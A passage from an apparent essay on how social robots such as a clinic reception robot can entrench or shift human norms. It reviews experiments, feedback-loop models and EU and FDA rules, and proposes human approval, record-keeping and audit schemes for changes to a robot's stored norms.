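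The argument depends on people treating the robot's behaviour as evidence of what other people want. In Bicchieri's account, a norm rests on beliefs about what enough others do and approve of, and visitors may not count the robot as one of those others. They may treat its outstretched hand like a recorded announcement at a railway station, which isn't evidence of what the other passengers think. Visitors have more reason to follow the robot if they believe it learns from patients than if they believe the manufacturer chose its greeting. The same behaviour could therefore entrench a norm in one clinic and have no effect in another.

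Robots might also produce new norms that nobody chose, because people adapt to what a machine can do. Voice assistants respond best to short commands, and some critics worry that users will start giving orders to people too. At the clinic, visitors might learn to stand where the robot's camera recognises them, and later expect each other to stand there.

A robot could also take over the enforcement of a norm. While it sends callers out of the waiting room, patients don't have to. If patients leave correction to the robot, as people in Rome seemed to leave it to each other when most kept their distance, then after a year only the robot may still be telling people to be quiet. On Malle's definition the norm would then be gone, because patients would no longer demand quiet of each other. The room would still be quiet, so the staff would notice the change only when the robot was away for repair.

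All this is reasoning about what could happen. A few experiments have tested whether robots move people's norms at all.

### Watching robots and people help each other

Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, showed 210 people in the United States videos of a simulated city in 2050. In each scene, a person or robot warned of an oncoming car, pointed out a road closure or picked up misplaced trash. One group watched robots help people, another watched people help robots, and a third watched people help people.

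Participants rated the kind of help shown in their videos from −10 (prohibited) to 10 (required), once before seeing it and again after two rounds of videos. They then imagined being the helper and rated their own duty to help a robot or a person.

| What the group watched | Rating before | Rating after | Own duty to help a robot | Own duty to help a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
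| People helping robots | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| People helping people | 4.0 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Ratings rose in all three groups, though the overall rise only just reached statistical significance. No group watched a version of the street scenes with no helping, so part of the rise could come from answering the same question twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

The participants' sense of their own duty is more informative. Those who had watched people help robots felt only slightly more obliged to help a robot than those who had never seen a robot receive help (2.2 versus 1.6). With groups of about 70, that difference could easily be due to chance. Watching robots help people had a much larger effect, raising the felt duty to help a robot almost to the level of the duty to help a person. Chi and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity.

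This result gives some support to the idea that robots can create norms nobody chose. A company that programs its robots to be helpful may also be creating a duty to help them. The result supports the argument about entrenchment less well, because seeing others follow a norm did little to strengthen the participants' own sense of duty. The norm was also about robots, and most people have no settled habits with robots, whereas patients have been shaking hands all their lives.

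### A question that weakens a norm

*Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) reports experiments that Jackson ran with Tom Williams on robots that take spoken orders. When an order is ambiguous, such robots often ask for clarification before checking whether the order is acceptable. If someone says "destroy the computer" in a room with two computers, the robot asks which one. People usually ask only for information they need, so the question implies that the robot is willing to destroy one of the computers.

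In the first experiment, 60 people read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. Half then read that the robot was told to destroy "the computer" and responded by asking whether to destroy the left or the right one. The other half read the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "destroy". Before and after reading the exchange, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy a computer. Ratings rose more in the group that read the "destroy" version.

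The second experiment used videos of the robot Pepper and an order to knock over a computer. Among 58 people, permissibility ratings rose more after this exchange than after one about inspecting a computer. The difference was about one standard deviation (95% credible interval 0.5 to 1.6), which is a large effect for one short question.

However, the two groups had heard different orders as well as different questions. Hearing a seemingly reasonable person order the robot to knock over a computer might have shifted the ratings by itself. Jackson acknowledges this. A third experiment, designed to test a better way for the robot to respond, largely removes the problem. All 80 participants watched a person ask Pepper to steal a cash box when there were two boxes. In one version Pepper asked which box, and in the other it refused to steal either because stealing is forbidden. Participants who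 had heard the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The request was the same in both versions, so the difference in ratings came from Pepper's answer.

This third experiment has no ratings from before the video, so it cannot show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it. The video with the question also ended before the robot would have refused. In either case, a single sentence from a robot changed what people said was permissible, which is the most direct evidence so far that robots can shift norms. But the norms concerned theft and damage to property, and the experiments show at most that a robot can weaken or reinforce a norm still in force. They did not test whether a robot can preserve one that people are abandoning.

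### Do people conform to robots?

Research on conformity starts from an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. According to *The power of social influence*, Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of the trials in which the actors were wrong, and the average across 44 close replications was 25%.

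The results are mixed when robots take the place of the actors. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises the main studies: Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, Salomons and colleagues did find it, and Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) describes experiments of this kind with children aged seven to nine and the small humanoid robot Nao, and mentions adults who conformed to robots when in the minority. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* concludes that children under ten tend to conform and that adults have resisted in many studies. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* describes the question as still open.

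Adults resisted the robots in these tests, but they may be more easily influenced when they don't know the norm. *Moral conformity in a digital world* explains that people conform either to gain a group's approval or because they think the group knows better. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* reports that when researchers separated these motives, people sought approval more from other humans but relied on computers, robots and humans to a similar extent for information. An adult who can see which line is longer doesn't need information from a robot, but a new patient who wonders how people greet each other at a clinic might. However, *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people trusted artificial agents less in social tasks than in analytical ones, so the new patient may still prefer to watch the other patients.

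A robot may also influence people it isn't addressing. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Kaneko and colleagues found that watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. If greetings work the same way, the robot could affect people in the waiting room more than it affects the person at the desk.

Questionnaires may overstate such effects. In *Who will you imitate?*, schoolchildren played an imitation game with the robot Nao, which sometimes made unconventional movements. In the questionnaire, the children reported imitating the robot more than the video showed. The studies by Jackson and by Chi and colleagues relied entirely on what people said, so behaviour may have changed less than participants' ratings suggest.

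### No study has followed a norm to its end

Chi and colleagues took all their measurements in one online session, and Jackson's participants answered immediately after reading a description or watching a video. Conformity experiments also record people's answers moments after the robots give theirs. Chi and colleagues don't know whether the effects would last beyond the session, and Jackson leaves open whether they would last after people leave the room.

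No known study shows a robot delaying the end of a norm. To test for this, researchers would need to study a norm already in decline, in several places where a robot follows it and several without a robot. They would have to measure what people do and think for months or years, preferably continuing after the robots are removed. Until then, entrenchment through a robot's influence on people is a plausible risk of unknown size. Entrenchment through a robot's own records can be shown by arithmetic, without such an experiment.

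### A robot that counts its own behaviour

Suppose 40% of people still follow a norm, and robots, which always follow it, account for 30% of the acts that a robot records. The recorded rate is

0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 100% = 58%

A robot that drops a norm when recorded compliance falls below 50% would therefore keep this one, although most people have abandoned it. If a share h of people follow the norm, and robots that always follow it make up a share r of the recorded acts, the recorded rate of compliance is (1 − r)h + r. With a cutoff of c, the robot drops the norm only when h falls below (c − r) / (1 − r).

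| Robots' share of recorded acts | Recorded rate when 40% of people follow the norm | Human compliance at which a robot with a 50% cutoff drops the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | Below 50% |
| 10% | 46% | Below 44% |
| 20% | 52% | Below 38% |
| 30% | 58% | Below 29% |
| 50% | 70% | Never |

If human compliance falls by 2 percentage points a year and robots perform 30% of the recorded acts, the robot drops the norm nearly 11 years later than it would if only human acts were recorded. Once robots perform half of the recorded acts, the robot keeps the norm even if no human follows it. A single reception robot could reach that share because it greets every visitor, while most visitors greet only one or two other people.

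Removing the robot's acts from the data brings the recorded rate back to 40%. That is the share of people who shake hands now, but the share might be different without the robot. Suppose only 25% of visitors would shake hands without the robot, and its example persuades a fifth of the rest. Then 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 40% shake hands, and 15 of those 40 percentage points are due to the robot.

With the same influence, a robot that uses filtered counts and a 50% cutoff keeps offering handshakes until only 37.5% of visitors would shake hands without its example. If it also counts its own acts as 30% of the total, it continues until only about 11% would. Filtering therefore removes most, but not all, of the delay in this example. When the robot using filtered counts stops, compliance drops from 50% towards 37.5%, and the staff may mistake the end of the robot's influence for a sudden change of opinion.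 The one-fifth figure for the robot's influence is invented, since no experiment has measured it for an everyday norm.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers to another road and prevent the jam. Retraining a system on fresh data may not solve the problem, since the system can settle on a prediction that fits the data only because it helped produce that data.

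If the robot's presence keeps the clinic's handshake rate at the stored 40%, a cumulative-sum test will find no discrepancy and raise no alarm. A survey asking what people do would also confirm the figure. Agreement between the stored norm and the evidence normally suggests that the norm is current, but here it shows only that the norm is correct while the robot is there.

### Feedback loops between language models and opinion

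The most detailed recent work on such loops concerns chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs again. In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The language model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the language model's belief a weight λ₂. A user's own opinion comes back to her as part of the model's answer, and she counts it as fresh evidence. If

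(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the double counting feeds on itself, and the group is certain to settle on a false value with growing confidence. Otherwise, it reaches the true one. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

A norm has no true value apart from the community that holds it, so this model doesn't apply directly to whether people should shake hands. It fits better with the question of how many patients want handshakes, which has a true answer that people get wrong in pluralistic ignorance. A robot that learns from greetings and greets people accordingly would cause the same double counting if visitors took its greeting as independent evidence. But unlike the users in the model, people in a waiting room can talk to each other, and one honest conversation about handshakes adds evidence that did not pass through the robot.

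Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was their own pooled opinions. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one extreme. The artificial people were copies of a small language model that were told how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows that such a loop can cause this convergence, but not that real people behave this way.

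Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models, looking for changes in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

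These findings concern what people write to a chatbot. They make it more plausible that machines and their users influence each other, but they don't measure how a robot's handshake affects the way people greet each other in a waiting room.

### Keeping the robot's influence out of the data

The clinic can at least stop the robot from counting its own acts. The record of each act should include whether a person or a robot performed it and who started the exchange. A visitor who takes the robot's outstretched hand shows that she doesn't refuse handshakes, but not that she would have offered one. Only greetings that people start with each other should count towards the handshake's prevalence. If several robots share their data, each has to leave out the others' acts as well.

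If a robot learns only from people it hasn't influenced, it may have too little data, or data that doesn't represent the community. For example, if it greets everyone at the door, the only uninfluenced visitors are those who come while it is charging, and they may all be early risers. The staff can avoid this by switching off the robot's greeting on days chosen at random. Suppose visitors and receptionists shake hands in 40% of greetings on ordinary days and 30% on days without the robot's greeting. Detecting that 10-point gap reliably takes about 400 greetings of each kind, or 80 days in total at ten greetings a day. It will take longer if greetings on the same day resemble each other. Regular visitors also keep habits they picked up from the robot on days when it doesn't greet them, so the comparison will tend to understate the robot's lasting effect.

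A comparison site without a robot avoids this problem if few people visit both places. Because two clinics can have different norms from the start, the staff should compare changes instead of levels. If handshakes fall from 60% to 40% at a clinic without a robot and only from 65% to 55% at the clinic with one, the robot may have held the norm up by 10 points. But with 400 respondents in each of the four surveys, the clinics could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more between the two changes. Other differences between the clinics, such as an older group of patients, could also explain the result. Using several pairs of clinics would make the comparison more convincing but cost more, and an operator that has put robots in all its clinics has none left to compare them with.

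Both methods only measure the robot's influence, so they help only if the staff are prepared to change what the robot does.

### Acting less firmly on contested norms

The staff could lower the deontic force of an entry when people disagree about it. This reduces the robot's influence only if it changes the robot's behaviour. For example, lowering the handshake entry from +0.4 to +0.35 would not change the robot's behaviour, because the entry would still outweigh efficiency at 0.3.

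This remedy favours whoever contests a norm. If visitors with a cough complain about being offered masks, lowering the mask entry rewards them at the expense of the people sitting next to them, who may want the norm but have had no reason to speak up. It can also make the robot abandon a norm early, while most people still support it. The clinic should therefore use the survey questions about private opinion and other patients' views, not the number of complaints, to decide whether a norm is contested.

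When a norm is in doubt, a robot that tries to stay neutral still takes a side. For instance, it might shake hands only when a visitor offers, but where people expect a receptionist to offer a handshake, keeping its hands at its sides is what an opponent of the custom would do. In Jackson's experiments, the question "the left one or the right one?" expressed no view on destroying computers, yet people who encountered such questions found the destruction more acceptable. Likewise, if the clinic's robot asked a caller whether he would like to talk by the window or by the door, it would imply that calls in the waiting room are fine.

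A robot can leave the recorded rate of a custom exactly unchanged by following it as often as people do. If people offer a hand in 40% of greetings and the robot does too, the recorded rate stays at 40% however many people the robot greets. But each visitor meets the robot only once or twice, and sees it greet one person warmly and the next coolly for no apparent reason. That could be more offensive than always offering a hand or never offering one. The 40% may also already include the robot's earlier influence, which copying the rate would preserve.

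Every setting influences people, so the staff can compare how hard each one makes it to act differently. If the robot waits, a visitor who likes handshakes only has to hold out her hand, but if it offers first, a visitor who dislikes them has to refuse in front of others, which people in a state of pluralistic ignorance avoid. This favours waiting. If the robot doesn't intervene in phone calls, a patient who wants quiet has to confront a stranger, whereas a caller whom the robot asks to step outside can easily say no.

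## Approving, recording and reversing changes to the norm set

Before the clinic decides whether its robot should offer handshakes or wait for them, it has to find out whether patients still expect them. A survey is a better way to find out than relying on a manager's judgment or holding a vote. Someone with the authority then has to decide how the robot should act on the results.

### Who should decide

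The IEEE Global Initiative recommends consulting users, designers and community representatives before adding a norm or changing the priority or content of an existing one. No single group at the clinic is well placed to decide alone. The manufacturer understands the robot's limits but doesn't know the waiting room, while the clinic's managers may favour whatever shortens the queue, even though they know the room well. The norms at stake are the patients', but most patients spend only a few minutes a year at the desk.

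It also limits what users and communities can decide. A household may choose how often a care robot checks on a patient, but it may not have the robot use derogatory language about social groups, because the wider community's norms take precedence. Where local norms are themselves racist or sexist, the community may have to be persuaded to accept broader principles. If most of the clinic's patients wanted the robot to greet men before women, the clinic should refuse to store that norm, even though a survey would measure it correctly.

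*Ethically Aligned Design* describes three ways to make norm changes transparent. The system can keep a log users can consult, announce a change and invite discussion with the designer, or propose a change and let the community decide, for example through a representative crowdsourced panel. The IEEE Global Initiative expects the choice to depend on the machine's sophistication and role, and says nobody has yet established best practices.

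At the clinic, a log would help staff and auditors, but few visitors would read it. A notice at the desk would reach more people, though mostly those with strong views would reply. A panel comes closest to obtaining consent, but it is too small to measure support for a norm. If 60% of patients want to keep a norm, a random panel of 15 still has about a 21% chance of voting against it. So the panel should see the survey results first and decide only what the robot should do about them.

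### Should the robot change entries alone?

One reason to let a robot update its own norms is speed. In spring 2020, the distances people preferred to keep grew within weeks, while a panel might have needed a month just to meet. Another reason is local fit, since central staff may impose one value on clinics with different norms. Workload is a third. An operator with 200 robots and 40 entries in each has 8,000 entries to maintain, and one 15-minute review of each entry per year would take 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job. Reviewers with that workload may start approving everything.

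A robot that updates its own norms can mistake random variation in people's behavior for a change in the community's norms, and a few regular visitors can shift its norms. It also becomes less predictable. A patient who got a handshake from the robot on Monday but not on Thursday can't tell whether she has done something wrong, and the receptionist can't explain the difference.

The IEEE Global Initiative warns that learning norms without public or expert review has harmful consequences. It cites a 2018 workshop paper on fairness in machine learning, which is weak evidence about robots and etiquette. A stronger reason for review is that some mistakes offend people or expose them to harm before anyone notices the error.

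### A proposed division by consequence

The clinic could require higher-level approval for changes likely to have more serious consequences. This is a proposal that no known study has tested.

| Change | Who decides | How others learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter, such as standing distance, moves within limits set in advance | The robot | Log |
| The force of an existing norm changes | A reviewer who did not propose the change | Notice at the desk, with two weeks for objections |
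| A norm is new, disappears, changes from "do" to "don't", or extends to a new context | A panel of patients, after a survey | Published decision |

Under this scheme, the robot can change the distance entry from 1 metre to 1.1 metres by itself, but it needs approval to change it to 2 metres. The limits have to be measured from the last approved value. If they were measured from the current value, a robot that added 5 cm a week would reach 2 metres in 20 weeks without anyone approving it.

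A reviewer should approve even small changes of force, because the handshake entry, for example, only narrowly outweighs efficiency.

The scheme doesn't allow for urgent changes. In March 2020, the robot had to stop offering its hand before any panel could meet. For such cases, the clinic can let any member of staff suspend an entry for up to two months. Suspension wouldn't have helped with masks, because the robot needed a new instruction to ask everyone to wear one. In such an emergency, staff can give the robot the health authority's advice as a separate, temporary instruction.

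A random panel can also leave out the people most affected by a change. If support for the mask norm fell to 48%, a panel might delete it, but patients with weak immune systems would bear most of the risk. If they make up 5% of patients, a random panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of them, so the clinic should reserve seats for these patients.

For phone calls, the scheme can require more review than necessary, because a stricter ban may not change what the robot does. The reviewer can check by replaying last month's logged situations with the old and new values. If the robot would have acted the same way every time, approval can take a minute.

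### A record for each norm

To judge a proposed change, a reviewer needs to know where the current value came from. The record below is an invented example in which the clinic suspends handshake offers in October 2026, surveys its patients in November and then presents the results to a panel.

| Field | Handshake entry, version 3 |
|---|---|
| Norm and force | Offer a handshake, +0.35 |
| Context | Visitor arrives at the desk, no outbreak |
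| Source | Survey question: "Are you supposed to shake hands at reception here?" |
| Date | 9–20 November 2026 |
| Sample | 400 patients, drawn at random from the appointment list |
| Result | 62% said yes; people shook hands in 48% of the greetings they started with each other |
| Approval | Patient panel, 11 votes to 4, 3 December 2026 |
| Last confirmation | 20 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 20 May 2029, or earlier if the health authority issues advice on contact |
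| On expiry | Accept handshakes but do not offer them, and ask staff to review |
| Previous version | Version 2, 12 October 2026: accept handshakes but do not offer them (staff suspension, no survey) |

When an entry was last confirmed matters more than when it was last changed. An entry from 2019 is current if a survey confirmed it last month, but one that someone edited last month on a hunch may not be.

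Each record needs to specify what the robot does after the entry expires. If the mask entry were simply dropped during a flu wave, the robot would stop offering masks when patients most needed them. For handshakes, the safer choice is to wait for the visitor to initiate, but for masks it is to keep offering them until someone has reviewed the entry.

### Reversing a change

Suppose the robot starts offering handshakes again on 7 December, and visitors refuse 31 of its first 50 offers. If 62% of visitors expected a handshake from the robot, about 19 refusals would be normal, and the chance of 31 or more would be less than one in a thousand. A receptionist checks the record and sees that the survey questions covered handshakes in general but not whether the robot should offer one.

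She restores the earlier setting the same day and adds a new version:

- **Version 4, 14 December 2026:** restores version 2.
- **Reason:** visitors refused 31 of 50 offers, and the survey question did not mention the robot.
- **Decided by:** the receptionist on duty, until the panel meets on 14 January.
- **Next step:** ask patients, "Should the robot offer to shake hands?"

Version 3 stays in the history so that nobody repeats the mistake in two years. A panel had to approve the change, but one person can withdraw it, because a delay would mean more awkward greetings. The panel still has to confirm the withdrawal, because otherwise a receptionist who disliked handshakes could overrule the patients indefinitely.

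A robot that keeps learning while in use may soon make the withdrawn change again, so staff should also restore the estimates behind the old entry or turn off automatic updating for that entry until the panel has met.

Restoring the previous version isn't always safe. If the clinic had introduced emergency entries in April 2020, reversing them in 2021 would have brought back the 2019 handshake during a pandemic. Entries can also depend on each other. If staff restored the handshake but left the distance at two metres, the robot would offer its hand from too far away for anyone to shake it. Staff should group such entries and check them together before a reversal.

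### EU law on systems that change after sale

Most of the relevant EU law concerns safety, so it affects a robot's manners only in certain cases. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers powered assemblies of linked parts, at least one of which moves, built for a specific application. This includes a reception robot with motorised arms but not a talking screen on a stand. The regulation exempts some household appliances and office equipment that other EU product rules cover, so a companion robot for the home may fall outside it.

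According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The testing company Nemko says this requirement also covers machinery with built-in AI systems that perform safety functions. Another testing company, Intertek (2025), points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". It is therefore unclear whether a robot that adjusts one stored number within fixed limits would count.

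Handshake rules don't perform a safety function. But if the learned one-metre distance also keeps the robot from running into people, the software that learns it probably performs one. The clinic can avoid this by choosing a robot with separate, fixed collision avoidance. An ordinary change of greeting is not a "substantial modification" under the regulation. That term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create or increase a danger requiring certain new protective measures.

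The EU's AI Act has a more direct rule on changes fixed in advance. For high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Providers must also monitor their high-risk systems after sale under a written plan.

These obligations are not yet fully in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

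The same amendment largely moves AI in machinery out of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must add the relevant high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, and that their effect will depend on how it words them. The added requirements must include monitoring after sale, but need not include the AI Act's rule on changes fixed in advance.

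Few social robots are likely to be classed as high-risk because of their machinery. The AI would have to be a safety component in a type of machine that requires outside assessment. AI used only for convenience or efficient service doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger people. The UK government expects relatively few current machines to meet the threshold, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

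A social robot is more likely to become high-risk through the list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition. The high-risk rules could apply to the clinic's robot if it inferred annoyance from visitors' faces to learn what they disapprove of. They might also apply if it identified repeat visitors by their faces, because the list includes remote biometric identification.

A model already on sale before the relevant date comes under the AI Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

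### A working model from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews plans for future changes to medical devices that use AI. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA authorises a device with such a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without submitting a new application for each one.

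Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. The guidance is also not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. It doesn't cover a robot that only greets patients, but the clinic could use the same three parts to set limits for its distance entry:

- **Planned change:** the robot may choose any distance between 95 cm and 1.25 metres for conversations at the desk.
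- **Method:** it averages at least 40 conversations between people, leaves out its own, and changes the value overnight.
- **Effects:** at 1.25 metres, a patient with poor hearing may miss what it says, so it moves closer on request.

The range extends further above one metre than below it because standing too close is a worse mistake than standing too far away. Any distance outside the range would need a reviewer's approval.

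The table summarises which rules are likely to cover different robots. The answers depend on each robot's intended purpose and are not legal advice.

| Robot | EU Machinery Regulation | EU high-risk AI rules | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception robot with moving arms and fixed collision avoidance | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The same robot, inferring emotions from faces | Yes | Probably, from December 2027 | No |
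| Reception robot whose learned distance prevents collisions | Yes, probably with outside assessment | Probably, by August 2028 | No |
| Companion robot for the home | Possibly exempt | Depends on its functions | No, unless it is a medical device |
| Robot whose AI helps to diagnose patients | Possibly | Probably | Available if the FDA reviews it as a medical device |

### An auditor's test

An auditor cannot tell from any of these rules whether a reception robot's norms are current. Four measures, also a proposal, would largely answer that question.

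| Measure | How to obtain it | Clinic robot, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of entries | Time since each entry's last confirmation | About seven and a half years for all four |
| Agreement with a fresh sample | Ask new respondents the original questions | Unknown |
| Delay | Time from a known change to the matching update | More than six years for handshakes, and still growing |
| Reversals | Number and share of changes withdrawn, and how quickly | None, because nobody has changed an entry |

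The fresh sample must be large enough to detect differences that matter, and the auditor should recruit it independently of the clinic's staff. A useful score is the share of entries where the new answers would make the robot act differently.

If the auditor can't test every entry, choosing entries at random works better than letting staff choose them. Suppose 8 of 40 entries are out of date. Checking ten at random would miss all eight only about 8% of the time.

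An auditor needs more than one measure. A sample taken today would probably not show that the distance entry was wrong during the pandemic. The delay in updating the entry would, but to measure it the auditor needs a dated event from outside the clinic, such as the first official advice on distancing.

There is no ideal number of reversals. Many reversals suggest hasty approvals, while an absence of reversals may mean either that every change was right or that nobody checked afterwards. The auditor should look up what prompted each reversal and how long the faulty entry was in use.

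Staff could also make old entries look new by clicking "confirm" on all of them the day before an inspection. A confirmation should count only if the record includes new evidence, such as survey answers or a dated count of what people did.
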